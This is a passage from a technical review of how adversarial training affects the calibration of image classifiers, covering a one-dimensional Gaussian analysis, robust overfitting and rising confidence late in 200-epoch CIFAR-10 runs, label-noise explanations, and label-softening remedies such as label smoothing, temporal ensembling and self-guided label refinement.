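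$$\int \frac{v\,g(v)\,g(-v)}{g(v)+g(-v)}\,dv = 0$$

because the integrand at −v is the negative of the integrand at v. The loss is convex in w, so this is the minimum.

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, proved that no classifier, however flexible, has a lower adversarial cross-entropy than this linear one on such data in any number of dimensions. If the attacker fixes the shift in advance, no classifier can have a lower loss than the best classifier for the shifted classes, and that classifier's loss is no higher under the worst attack against it. The lower weight therefore comes from the training objective, not from the classifier being linear.

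### Underconfidence on clean inputs

With μ = σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the weight is 2 after standard training and 1 after adversarial training. A clean input at x = 1 belongs to class +1 with probability 0.88, but the adversarially trained classifier gives it a confidence of only 0.73. The classifier is underconfident at every clean input except x = 0, where the probability and the confidence are both 0.5. Because it is never overconfident, its population ECE on clean inputs is its accuracy minus its mean confidence, 0.841 − 0.735 = 0.106. On adversarial inputs, its accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.691, and its ECE is zero.

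The standard classifier, by contrast, is calibrated on clean inputs but overconfident under attack. Its accuracy drops to 0.691 while its mean confidence is still 0.796, which gives an ECE of 0.105.

On clean inputs, the adversarially trained classifier becomes calibrated at the temperature

$$T = \frac{\mu-\epsilon}{\mu}$$

which restores the weight $2\mu/\sigma^2$. This temperature is always below 1, and in the example it is 0.5. Croce and colleagues also found fitted temperatures below 1 for most of the ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 models they examined.

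The argument doesn't depend much on the normal distribution. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, considered any two-class problem in which some inputs are ambiguous. Let $z$ be the true probability of class A at an input, α the probability the classifier gives it, and β the most by which an attack can lower the probability of either class. The average adversarial loss at that input is

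$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

and its minimum is at $\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$. Rearranged, this is

$$\alpha - \tfrac12 = (1-2\beta)\,\big(z-\tfrac12\big)$$

so the attack pulls the optimal probability towards one half. If $z$ is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the best output is 0.82. The derivation treats β as a constant, although a network can reduce it by making its output flatter around the data. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

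### No single weight suits clean and adversarial inputs

In practice, the weight does not stay at 1 during adversarial training, because a network's logits tend to keep growing. The table shows the effect of a growing weight in the example. Clean accuracy is 0.841 and robust accuracy is 0.691 in every row, and each ECE is the absolute value of the signed gap.

| Weight | Mean confidence, clean | Confidence minus accuracy, clean | Mean confidence, adversarial | Confidence minus accuracy, adversarial |
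|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.636 | −0.205 | 0.607 | −0.085 |
| 1 | 0.735 | −0.106 | 0.691 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.799 | −0.042 | 0.752 | +0.061 |
| 2 | 0.841 | 0 | 0.796 | +0.105 |
| 3 | 0.890 | +0.049 | 0.852 | +0.160 |

Increasing the weight up to 1 improves calibration on both clean and adversarial inputs. From 1 to 2, clean ECE falls from 0.106 to zero while adversarial ECE rises from zero to 0.105. Anyone who measured only clean inputs in this range would conclude that calibration was improving. Above 2, the classifier is overconfident on both. If the weight grew without limit, confidence would approach 1, and clean and adversarial ECE would approach their respective error rates, 0.159 and 0.309.

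The conflict between 1 and 2 comes from the data. At x = 1, 88% of clean inputs belong to class +1, but only 73% of adversarial inputs do. The classifier's output depends on x alone, so it has to give both groups the same probability. A compromise hardly helps, since the two ECEs sum to between 0.10 and 0.11 anywhere in this range. Replacing the temperature with a more flexible correction wouldn't help either, because it would still assign one probability to x = 1.

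In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) analysed how calibration depends on the scale of the weights for clean Gaussian data with any number of features. They describe a linear classifier by its expertise level, which depends only on the direction of its weight vector and determines its accuracy, and its confidence level, which is the length of that vector relative to the spread of the data. Calibration error is zero when the two levels are equal. In the one-dimensional example, the expertise level on clean inputs is 2μ/σ = 2, and adversarial training sets the confidence level to 1. An attack lowers the expertise level to 2(μ − ε)/σ = 1 but does not change the confidence level, so the two levels cannot be equal on both clean and adversarial inputs.

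A temperature fitted on clean inputs therefore worsens calibration under attack. With T = 0.5, the adversarially trained classifier moves from the second row of the table to the fourth, and its adversarial ECE rises from zero to 0.105. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a milder failure, without any attack, in models for satellite images. A temperature fitted on clear images barely changed the ECE on images with added cloud, which went from 0.400 to 0.403.

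### Why logits grow

In this example, training would stop at a weight of 1. The two classes overlap, so 31% of the adversarial inputs are on the wrong side of zero, and a higher weight increases the loss on them. In a finite training set, the classes may not overlap. If every training input is at least 0.7 from zero on its correct side, an attack with ε = 0.5 leaves it at least 0.2 from zero on that side, and increasing the weight always lowers the loss on every training input.

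*Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proved the general version for linear classifiers. If some linear classifier still separates the classes when every training point is under attack, the adversarial loss has no minimum at finite weights and approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. At a larger attack radius, where no linear classifier can separate the attacked points, there is a single finite solution, the same as that of ordinary training with an added penalty on the size of the weights. Adversarial training can therefore hold confidence down or let it grow indefinitely, depending on whether the model can fit the attacked training set.

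CIFAR-10 seems to be firmly in the second situation. For one pair of its classes, with 5,000 training images each, Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the lowest adversarial loss that any classifier could reach on the training images. It was zero up to an ℓ2 radius of about 4, eight times the usual 0.5. When they trained a ResNet-18 at a radius of 1, the training loss went to zero, but the test loss stayed around 1. When a network memorises its training images, the training objective does not keep it underconfident on them, nor does it ensure that the network's confidence on test images is appropriate.

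Training on a finite sample raises confidence, even without memorisation. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved that ordinary logistic regression is overconfident at every level of confidence when the number of parameters is a small but fixed fraction of the number of samples, even if the model has the correct form. The gap between confidence and accuracy is roughly proportional to that fraction. An adversarially trained classifier is therefore subject to two opposing effects, and the Gaussian example includes only the one that lowers confidence because it assumes unlimited data.

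Measurements on networks fit this account. According to *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022), cross-entropy training keeps increasing the length of the logit vector. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) tracked the largest logit on CIFAR-10 training images over 200 epochs. It quickly became large for nearly all images in standard training, but in adversarial training it stayed small for most images until very late, when it also became large. The study tracked logits rather than calibration error, but the timing suggests that calibration could change considerably late in training, and *Soften to Defend* (2024) does report better calibration in the middle of training than at the end.

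### Differences from image networks

A single weight applies equally to training and test inputs, but a network can behave differently on the two. At the end of training, Seguin and colleagues' adversarially trained networks had a high largest logit on most training images but still had a low one on many test images. The rise in the table may therefore overstate how much test confidence grows.

The example also has only one feature, so training against an attack can change the scale of the weights but not their direction. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) gives the optimal robust classifier for many features. Suppose there are two independent features with standard deviation 1 and class means of ±1 and ±0.25, and an attack can shift each feature by 0.5. The attack can therefore halve the distance between the class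 means on the first feature and remove it entirely on the second. The optimal weights change from 2 and 0.5 to 1 and 0, which lowers clean accuracy from 84.9% to 84.1%. A temperature of 0.5 again makes the classifier calibrated on clean inputs, but it can't recover the lost accuracy. The formulas of Bhagoji and colleagues and of Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues together imply that the required temperature is below 1 for any number of features.

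Deep networks also learn their features, and adversarial training changes which images they classify confidently. Seguin and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test images of each class by confidence. They found that 11.8% of images moved by more than half the length of the ranking between a standard and an adversarially trained network, compared with 1.1% between two adversarially trained networks. Temperature scaling preserves the order of confidences with two classes and changes it only slightly with ten, so a difference in scale cannot explain most of this reordering.

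Attacks are harder with more than two classes because, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, usually no single perturbation lines up with the weights of every class. They added that a deep network, unlike a linear one, can be nearly constant around each training point and still separate the classes. Both differences make an attack less damaging than in the two-class example, where it moves the logit by wε at every input, and should reduce the resulting underconfidence.

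Hayes warns against assuming that results for Gaussian data carry over to networks trained on CIFAR-10. In the Gaussian example, if ε exceeds μ, the best weight is zero, which gives every input a probability of 0.5. In simulations, however, the weight oscillated around zero and was positive more often than negative, even at ε = 20. Any positive weight gives the best possible clean accuracy, so adversarial training usually produced a classifier that was accurate on clean inputs despite the extremely strong attack. The CIFAR-10 networks did not behave this way.

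The classifier is calibrated on adversarial inputs only if the test attack has the same radius as the training attack. With the weight fixed at 1 and an attack of radius 0.25, accuracy is 0.773 and mean confidence is 0.711, so the classifier is underconfident by 0.063. At a radius of 1, accuracy is 0.5 and mean confidence is 0.675, so it is overconfident by 0.175. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* describes the same pattern for images with natural corruptions, where underconfidence on clean images can offset the overconfidence that data shift usually causes, but only for a specific amount of shift.

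## A 200-epoch training run: calibration error epoch by epoch

*Soften to Defend* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tracks one network's calibration through a full run of adversarial training. On adversarial test images, the network's ECE was 0.18 at the best checkpoint and 0.43 at the final one. Assuming the network was overconfident at every confidence level, a little over a third of this rise came from lower accuracy and the rest from higher confidence.

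Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for 200 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and cutting it tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. This run was the baseline for their main subject, a method for softening the training labels. It used ordinary one-hot labels, which give the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0.

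### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues found that training for as long as possible is bad practice in adversarial training. It is common in ordinary training because test performance usually holds up or improves long after a network has fitted its training images. Their adversarially trained Wide ResNet reached a robust accuracy of 56.8% on CIFAR-10 shortly after the first learning-rate cut, but averaged only 48.6% over the last five epochs, even though its loss on adversarial training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. By the same comparison, robust accuracy fell 6.7 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 points on ImageNet.

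Robust overfitting is not specific to plain PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of its schedule, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Smoother learning-rate schedules gave smoother curves that still declined, and their peaks were lower. Wider networks had higher peaks, but a large gap between peak and end remained at every width. (The size of the drop also depends on the training radius.)

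### Before and after the first learning-rate cut

In Yu and colleagues' run, robust accuracy on training and test images rose at almost the same pace until the first learning-rate cut. After that, robust training accuracy kept rising, while robust test accuracy peaked briefly and then fell. Under 20-step PGD, test accuracy was 50.7% at the best checkpoint and 41.4% at the final one. Clean accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.4% over the same period, so testing only on clean images would not have revealed the decline. In a similar 200-epoch run in Wei, Guo and Wang's *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), the best checkpoint came at epoch 108. If the timing was the same in Yu and colleagues' run, the decline took about 90 epochs.

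The length of the loss gradient with respect to the weights also changed when the learning rate was cut. It was nearly constant in the first phase, then rose unevenly and had not settled when training ended. In ordinary training on correctly labelled data, this length can fall to zero as the network fits the data. In earlier studies, it grew when many labels were wrong, and Yu and colleagues interpreted the rise as a sign that their network was memorising labels. When they replaced the abrupt cuts with a cosine learning rate schedule, the same two phases appeared, but the first lasted for a different number of epochs.

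They also plotted the network's mean confidence on correct predictions against its mean confidence on wrong ones. Both rose during training, on clean and on adversarial test images, whereas ideally the first would rise and the second would fall. This agrees with the late growth in logits that Seguin and colleagues observed.

### Calibration error on clean and adversarial images

On clean images, the adversarially trained network had a lower ECE than one trained the standard way, which Yu and colleagues attribute to its being less overconfident. On adversarial images, ECE rose during training from 0.18 to 0.43 under 10-step PGD and from 0.07 to 0.39 under Square attack.

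Added confidence harms calibration much less on clean images because far more of the predictions are correct. At the final checkpoint, the network classified 82% of clean images correctly, but only 41% of images under 20-step PGD. The two-class example behaves the same way when its weight grows from 1 to 2.

The low starting value under Square attack probably comes from the attack's stopping rule, which leaves a misclassified image close to the boundary between two classes. If the network spreads its probability over several classes, its confidence there can be well below 0.5. A network with larger logits assigns almost no probability to the other classes, so its confidence at the boundary is about 0.5, and changing one square patch can move the image some way past it. Wrong predictions would then become more confident late in training, even though the attack isn't designed to raise their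 confidence.

### Lost accuracy and added confidence

ECE under attack can rise because accuracy falls, confidence grows, or both. If every bin is overconfident, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so adding the reported accuracy and ECE gives the mean confidence.

| | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (20-step PGD) | 0.507 | 0.414 | −0.093 |
| ECE (10-step PGD) | 0.18 | 0.43 | +0.25 |
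| Implied mean confidence | 0.687 | 0.844 | +0.157 |

Lost accuracy accounts for 0.093 of the 0.25 rise in ECE, and added confidence accounts for the other 0.157. If the network had lost the same accuracy but its confidence had not changed, its ECE would have ended at about 0.27.

Under the same assumption, the final network's wrong predictions must have a mean confidence of at least 0.43/0.586 = 0.73 to produce this ECE, even if the network is completely certain of all its correct ones. At the best checkpoint, the minimum is only 0.37.

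If some bins are underconfident, the implied mean confidences are too high by 0.02 for each 0.01 of ECE from those bins. Underconfident bins are more likely at the best checkpoint, where confidence is lower, so the true increase in confidence may be larger than 0.157. The plotted confidences rise on both correct and wrong predictions, which confirms the direction of the change, though not its size.

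A second problem is that the ECE was measured with 10-step PGD and the accuracy with 20-step PGD. The shorter attack lowers accuracy less, so accuracy under 10-step PGD is probably somewhat higher than the table gives. Using that figure would raise both implied confidences, but it would change the split only if the extra ten steps lowered accuracy more at one checkpoint than at the other. A comparison of longer attacks suggests that this difference is small. *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (Zhang, Backes and Zhang, 2023) reports that going from 20 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by 0.3 points at the best checkpoint and by 0.6 at the final one.

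The rise under Square attack can't be split in this way, because Yu and colleagues don't report accuracy under that attack alone. Accuracy under AutoAttack, which includes Square attack, fell by 7.5 points, from 47.7% to 40.2%. If the fall under Square attack was similar, most of the 0.32 rise in ECE came from higher confidence. Yu and colleagues also tested images that PGD had perturbed to fool a different network, an adversarially trained ResNet-34. Accuracy on these images rose slightly between the two checkpoints, from 63.9% to 64.9%, so the late loss of accuracy may be largely confined to attacks on the network itself. There are no ECE figures for the transferred images, so it is unclear whether calibration also deteriorated on them.

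### How reliable the figures are

The ECE curves come from one architecture and one dataset, and Yu and colleagues report no spread over random seeds. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for a change of 0.25. With 10,000 test images, sampling noise in ECE is around 0.01. The final robust accuracy of Rice and colleagues' Wide ResNet varied by only about 0.4 points over the last five epochs, so the exact epoch at which training ends matters little. Differences between seeds are also modest where researchers have measured them. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* reports a standard deviation of 0.7 points over three seeds for the accuracy of adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10 networks under 100-step PGD. Under this attack, the chance that a network was more certain of a correct prediction than of a wrong one was 0.777, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Neither quantity is ECE, but seed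 effects on ECE would have to be many times larger to explain the rise.

The absolute values are less certain than the trend. Yu and colleagues define ECE with an exponent $m$ on each gap but don't state which value they used. Setting $m = 1$ gives the usual ECE, while a larger $m$ would give higher numbers for the same predictions. They cite Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht for the definition, so they probably used $m = 1$. They also call the network ResNet-18 in some places and PreAct-ResNet-18, a version with its layers in a slightly different order, in others. They caution that calibration over a whole dataset can be misleading about individual images.

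Other groups have closely reproduced the loss of accuracy. All runs below used CIFAR-10 and a radius of 8/255. Each cell gives the accuracy at the best and final checkpoints.

| Run | Network | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Soften to Defend* | ResNet-18 | 80.7% → 82.4% | 50.7% → 41.4% | 47.7% → 40.2% |
| Zhang, Backes and Zhang | PreActResNet-18 | 82.7% → 82.9% | 49.2% → 41.5% | 45.7% → 39.7% |
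| Zhang, Backes and Zhang | WideResNet-34 | 85.9% → 86.5% | 55.3% → 47.3% | 51.9% → 45.8% |

Zhang, Backes and Zhang also come closest to replicating the finding about confidence. They used the same 200-epoch schedule and measured the variance of the logits on adversarial images, which is high when one class has a much larger logit than the others. On training images under attack, this variance was higher at the final checkpoint than at the best one. This supports the rise in confidence, but it cannot confirm the size of the calibration error because logit variance doesn't take accuracy into account.

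They then tested whether overconfidence contributes to overfitting. Starting from the final network, they trained for one more epoch with an added step that reduced the logit variance. As they made this step larger, robust test accuracy rose and then fell. When they used the step throughout training, the PreActResNet-18 ended at 45.6% robust test accuracy instead of 41.5%. Its best checkpoint also improved, to 52.2%, so accuracy still dropped 6.7 points from the best checkpoint to the final network, compared with 7.7 without the step. Overconfidence therefore seems to contribute to overfitting, but reducing it in this way left most of the overfitting in place.

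Few other papers follow confidence through training. *Batch-in-Batch* (2024) plots how far a PGD-trained network's predictions are from uniform on training and test images, but doesn't compare this with accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) supplements its accuracy results with ECE for adversarially trained networks. It compares finished networks, so its figures don't show when the error arises.

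### Labels that no longer fit the image

Yu and colleagues attribute the late deterioration to memorised label noise, an idea from Dong, Liu and Shang's *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021). Adversarial training perturbs an image but keeps its label. If the perturbation makes the image more ambiguous, the old label is too certain. Suppose a group of identical images certainly belongs to one class, and an attack reduces the probability of that class to 90%. Relabelling the perturbed images according to the new probabilities would give about 10% of them a different label. The training set keeps the old label for all of them, so about 10% of their labels are effectively wrong.

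Dong and colleagues proved a lower bound on the fraction of wrong labels, $p_e$, for an attack on an ideal classifier that outputs the true class probabilities:

$$p_e \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

Here $q$ is the average true probability of the labelled class on the clean images, and $N$ is the number of images. $L$ is the limit on how fast the true probability can change with the image, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the smallest and largest values of its curvature. The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. Its main term grows with the radius ε and with the ambiguity of the clean images, $1-q$.

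The theorem guarantees nothing if the clean images are unambiguous, because $q$ is then 1, the main term vanishes and the bound is negative. Most CIFAR-10 photographs have a fairly clear class, and with 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the last term alone subtracts 0.006 from the bound. A second theorem covers attacks on a trained network, but it requires the network's output to be close to the true probabilities. The proof groups nearby training images together, and if every image is its own group, the bound on the network's error exceeds 1, the largest possible error. The theory therefore makes label noise plausible but does not establish how much of it occurs in CIFAR-10 training.

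The experiments are more convincing. Dong and colleagues perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network on this fixed set with standard training. The new network clearly overfitted at a radius of 16/255, whereas a network trained on the unperturbed images did not. Overfitting therefore doesn't require an attack that changes during training. Random Gaussian noise produced no overfitting even at 80/255, so heavy perturbation alone isn't enough to cause it. They also ran adversarial training at the usual radius of 8/255 on only the images that an ensemble of networks classified most confidently. This weakened the overfitting, as the theory predicts for less ambiguous data.

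In standard training with many wrong labels, test error can fall, rise and then fall again, which is called epoch-wise double descent. When Dong and colleagues adversarially trained a large network at a fixed learning rate, its robust error followed the same pattern, beginning to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network only overfitted, and the error of a small one fell throughout. Rice and colleagues had concluded that double descent and robust overfitting were separate phenomena, but they had trained for far fewer epochs.

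Yu and colleagues add two measurements: the rising gradient and an estimate of how much information the weights contain about the labels. The estimate also increases after the first cut, but it is an upper bound that depends on Gaussian approximations. Both measurements show only that the run resembles training on noisy labels.

### From wrong labels to overconfidence

Label noise alone would not make a network overconfident under attack. ECE on adversarial images counts a prediction as correct if it matches the original label, so the test labels are noisy in the same way as the training labels. If 10% of the labels in some group of images don't fit, a network that gives the class that fits the image a probability of 0.9 is well calibrated on that group. In the two-class example, adversarial training leads to this kind of solution, and the adversarial ECE is zero.

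Calibration starts to worsen when the network memorises individual training labels. It can then reach nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training images, and raising its confidence in all of them lowers the cross-entropy loss further. Memorisation doesn't help on test images, but the logits are still large, so the network is highly confident with an accuracy of 41%.

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) likewise attributes robust overfitting to excessive memorisation of one-hot labels. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) gives a simpler demonstration, in which networks memorised deliberately randomised labels. Their error under PGD rose sharply with the amount of label noise, while their error on clean images grew much more slowly. This matches the run in *Soften to Defend*, where robust accuracy fell by nine points and clean accuracy did not fall. Neither paper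 links its results to ECE, so the claim that memorisation leads to miscalibration still depends on the timing of the curves and the argument above.

### Hard images, network size and shared features

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports memorisation as an explanation but makes wrong labels look like a less complete one. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy began to rise on the 10,000 hardest images and fall on the test set. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images hardly changed, so late in training the network was mostly fitting the hard ones.

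Learning the hard images does not help the network classify new images under attack. A network trained on the 5,000 hardest images could classify up to 100% of them correctly under attack, while a network trained without them scored 0% on them. Removing the 10,000 hardest images from training raised robust test accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4%, but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. Lee and colleagues also gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels, and robust test accuracy changed during training in much the same way as before, so it seems to matter little whether these images' labels are correct, as long as the network memorises them.

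Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, attribute the problem to the size of the network. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and counted the training images that all 60 misclassified under attack at their best epoch. There were 8,979 such images for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. Labels that didn't fit the images would be expected to give a large network as much difficulty as a small one, so Lee and Chung conclude that the cause is limited capacity and not corrupted data. But a larger network might also have memorised more images by its best epoch, which would reduce the count without the network generalising better.

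Wei and colleagues propose a different mechanism, based on features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help to rule out the eight classes other than "automobile" and "truck", but they also raise the logit of the wrong vehicle, which training on one-hot labels penalises. Wei and colleagues measured how similar the features behind each pair of classes were on adversarial images. The similarity increased up to the best checkpoint, at epoch 108, and had dropped considerably by epoch 200. They infer that the network first learns shared features and later discards them because this further reduces the training loss. Discarding them would also move probability from similar classes to the predicted one and so raise confidence, but Wei and colleagues did not measure calibration.

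The attack used in training also affects robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares PGD training of a ResNet-18 with BETA, whose attack is designed to cause misclassification directly rather than to raise the training loss. The PGD-trained network overfitted after the first learning-rate cut, whereas the best and final checkpoints of the BETA-trained network performed about equally well. BETA also keeps the original labels on perturbed images, so keeping them can't be sufficient for robust overfitting. Checking whether a BETA-trained network's adversarial ECE also stays flat would directly test the link between overfitting and late miscalibration.

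### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is to stop training early or, equivalently, keep the best checkpoint. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and chose the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on them. It reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. None of the regularisation and data augmentation methods they tried clearly did better than early stopping on its own. Only combining early stopping with additional unlabelled images improved robust accuracy significantly, to 59.8%.

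Early stopping was meant to preserve accuracy, but in the run by Yu and colleagues it would also have reduced adversarial ECE from 0.43 to 0.18 under PGD and from 0.39 to 0.07 under Square attack, while lowering clean accuracy by less than two points. An ECE of 0.18 is still large, and calibration error on the held-out images could serve as a second criterion for choosing the checkpoint. With 1,000 images, noise alone produces an ECE of about 0.04, so this criterion would easily detect a rise from 0.18 to 0.43 but could not identify the best epoch precisely.

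The choice of checkpoint also affects calibration in other kinds of training. *On-manifold Adversarial Data Augmentation Improves Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) compares CIFAR-10 networks at their last epoch and at the epoch with the highest validation accuracy. With most training methods, calibration error was higher at the last epoch.

Someone who has only the final checkpoint could instead fit temperature scaling on adversarial images. This would not recover the nine points of robust accuracy, and it would also lower confidence on clean images, which the final network classifies correctly twice as often as adversarial ones.

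## Softer training labels and their effect on late-epoch calibration

If memorising one-hot labels makes a network overconfident late in adversarial training, softening the labels should reduce that overconfidence. Cross-entropy on an image is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the label, so with a one-hot label, more confidence in the true class always lowers the loss. If the label gives the true class a probability of 0.9, the loss is lowest when the network predicts 0.9 and rises when it predicts more.

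Full confidence in the original label is especially hard to justify for a perturbed image, because the label may no longer fit, and some images are close to a class boundary even before perturbation. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* ranked training images by their adversarial loss for two networks trained from different random seeds, and the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.85 (1 would mean the same order). Which images are hard therefore depends largely on the dataset, and one-hot labels are most likely to be too certain for these hard images.

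### Label smoothing

Label smoothing mixes the one-hot label with a uniform distribution over the K classes:

$$\mathbf{y} = (1-r)\,\mathbf{y}_{\text{hard}} + \frac{r}{K}\,\mathbf{1}$$

With ten classes and smoothing r = 0.2, the training label assigns 0.82 to the true class and 0.02 to each other class. The loss is lowest when the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.82/0.02) = 3.71. This target is the same for a clear photograph and an ambiguous one. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) instead vary the smoothing for each input according to how easily an attack can change the model's prediction for it.

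Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tried smoothing levels r from 0 to 0.4 on CIFAR-10 in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. The AutoAttack accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose from 48.5% without smoothing to 49.2% at r = 0.2 and r = 0.3, then fell to 48.8% at r = 0.4. Clean accuracy hardly changed. They attribute the gain to better-calibrated confidence, but support this with accuracies, not a calibration measure. They also trained for only 110 epochs and reported the best checkpoint, so we can learn little about late training from their results.

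*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* trained for 200 epochs and reported results for both checkpoints. Accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 53.7% to 48.9% with label smoothing and from 52.6% to 44.9% without it, so smoothing removed a little over a third of the robust overfitting.

Pang and colleagues warn that label smoothing can mask gradients, so gradient-based attacks fail even though harmful perturbations exist. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) examined networks trained with smoothed labels alone and concluded that their apparent robustness was not real. Attacks with larger steps, restarts and different starting points broke it. The gains under AutoAttack are more credible because AutoAttack includes an attack that needs no gradients.

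### Temporal ensembling

Temporal ensembling keeps a running average of the network's own predictions on each training image. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* updates the average once per epoch, using the clean image:

$$\mathbf{p}_i \leftarrow \eta\,\mathbf{p}_i + (1-\eta)\,f(x_i), \qquad \eta = 0.9$$

A prediction from ten epochs ago still has about a third of the weight of the latest one. The one-hot label stays in the loss, but a second term penalises predictions on the perturbed image $x_i'$ that differ from the average:

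$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x_i'), y_i) + w\,\|f(x_i') - \hat{\mathbf{p}}_i\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{p}}_i$ is the average rescaled to sum to 1. The weight w rises gradually to 30. According to *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022), the penalty takes effect close to the first learning-rate cut. By then the network has fitted the easy images, while its average prediction on the hard ones is still uncertain.

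At full weight the penalty is strong. Suppose there are two classes and the average gives each a probability of 0.5. The loss is then $-\ln p + 60(p-0.5)^2$, where p is the probability the network gives the true class on the perturbed image, and it is lowest at p = 0.516. But if the network becomes more confident on the clean image, the average follows over the next ten epochs or so, and the penalty then allows more confidence on the perturbed image too.

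In the 200-epoch runs, temporal ensembling reduced the late drop in AutoAttack accuracy from 5.9 to 1.0 points. The comparison covers accuracy but not calibration.

### Self-guided label refinement

Self-guided label refinement (SGLR) is the method that *Soften to Defend* proposes, and the only one of these label-softening methods with published ECE figures for both checkpoints under attack. Given the late rise in confidence, Yu and colleagues expected an average over earlier predictions to be better calibrated than the latest ones. The method builds each label in three steps. It mixes the network's outputs on the clean image x and the perturbed image x′, adds the result to a moving average, and combines the average with the one-hot label:

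$$\tilde f = \lambda f(x) + (1-\lambda) f(x')$$
$$\tilde p_t = \alpha\,\tilde p_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde f$$
$$\mathbf{y} = r\,\tilde p_t + (1-r)\,\mathbf{y}_{\text{hard}}$$

Unlike label smoothing, this gives more probability to classes that resemble the true one. (The published pseudocode differs from the formulas: it computes the mixed label but then uses only the moving average in the loss. This is probably a slip.)

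The averaging matters more than it may seem. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the prediction minus the label. If the label used only the current prediction f on the same image, and the algorithm treated it as a constant, the gradient would be

$$f - \big[r f + (1-r)\,\mathbf{y}_{\text{hard}}\big] = (1-r)\,(f - \mathbf{y}_{\text{hard}})$$

This is the ordinary one-hot gradient, scaled down, so the network would still become fully confident, only more slowly. SGLR can do better because its labels lag behind the network and include the clean prediction, but they could still approach one-hot with enough further training.

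There was no sign of this within 200 epochs. The table compares SGLR with the plain run on one-hot labels.

| Attack | Labels | ECE, best checkpoint | ECE, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-step PGD | One-hot | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 10-step PGD | SGLR | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Square attack | One-hot | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Square attack | SGLR | 0.20 | 0.22 |

SGLR prevented the late rise in ECE under both attacks. At the final checkpoint, the SGLR network's accuracy under 20-step PGD was 55.9%, compared with 41.4% for the plain network. If both networks were overconfident at every confidence level, SGLR's higher accuracy accounts for 0.145 of the 0.33 difference in ECE under PGD, and its lower confidence accounts for the other 0.185.

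Under Square attack, however, the plain network's best checkpoint had an ECE of 0.07, well below either SGLR figure. Stopping the plain run early would therefore have given better calibration under this attack than using SGLR. The most likely explanation is that SGLR made the network underconfident. Square attack usually leaves more predictions correct than PGD does, so if training restrains a network's confidence, that confidence can easily fall below its accuracy. This is a conjecture, because Yu and colleagues do not report the network's accuracy under Square attack or whether it was overconfident or underconfident. They do write that the model is "still not well-calibrated".

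Yu and colleagues also tested SGLR on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the training labels randomised. A network trained on one-hot labels eventually fitted nearly all the training labels, but with SGLR, training accuracy stayed below the share of untouched labels, which suggests that SGLR does prevent memorisation. When they varied the mixing weight r, robust accuracy rose from 43.7% at r = 0 to 54.9% at r = 0.2, then fell to 48.3% at r = 0.8, where clean accuracy was only 69.1%. Most of the benefit therefore came from labels that still gave the true class a probability of at least 0.8.

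### Annealing self-distillation rectification

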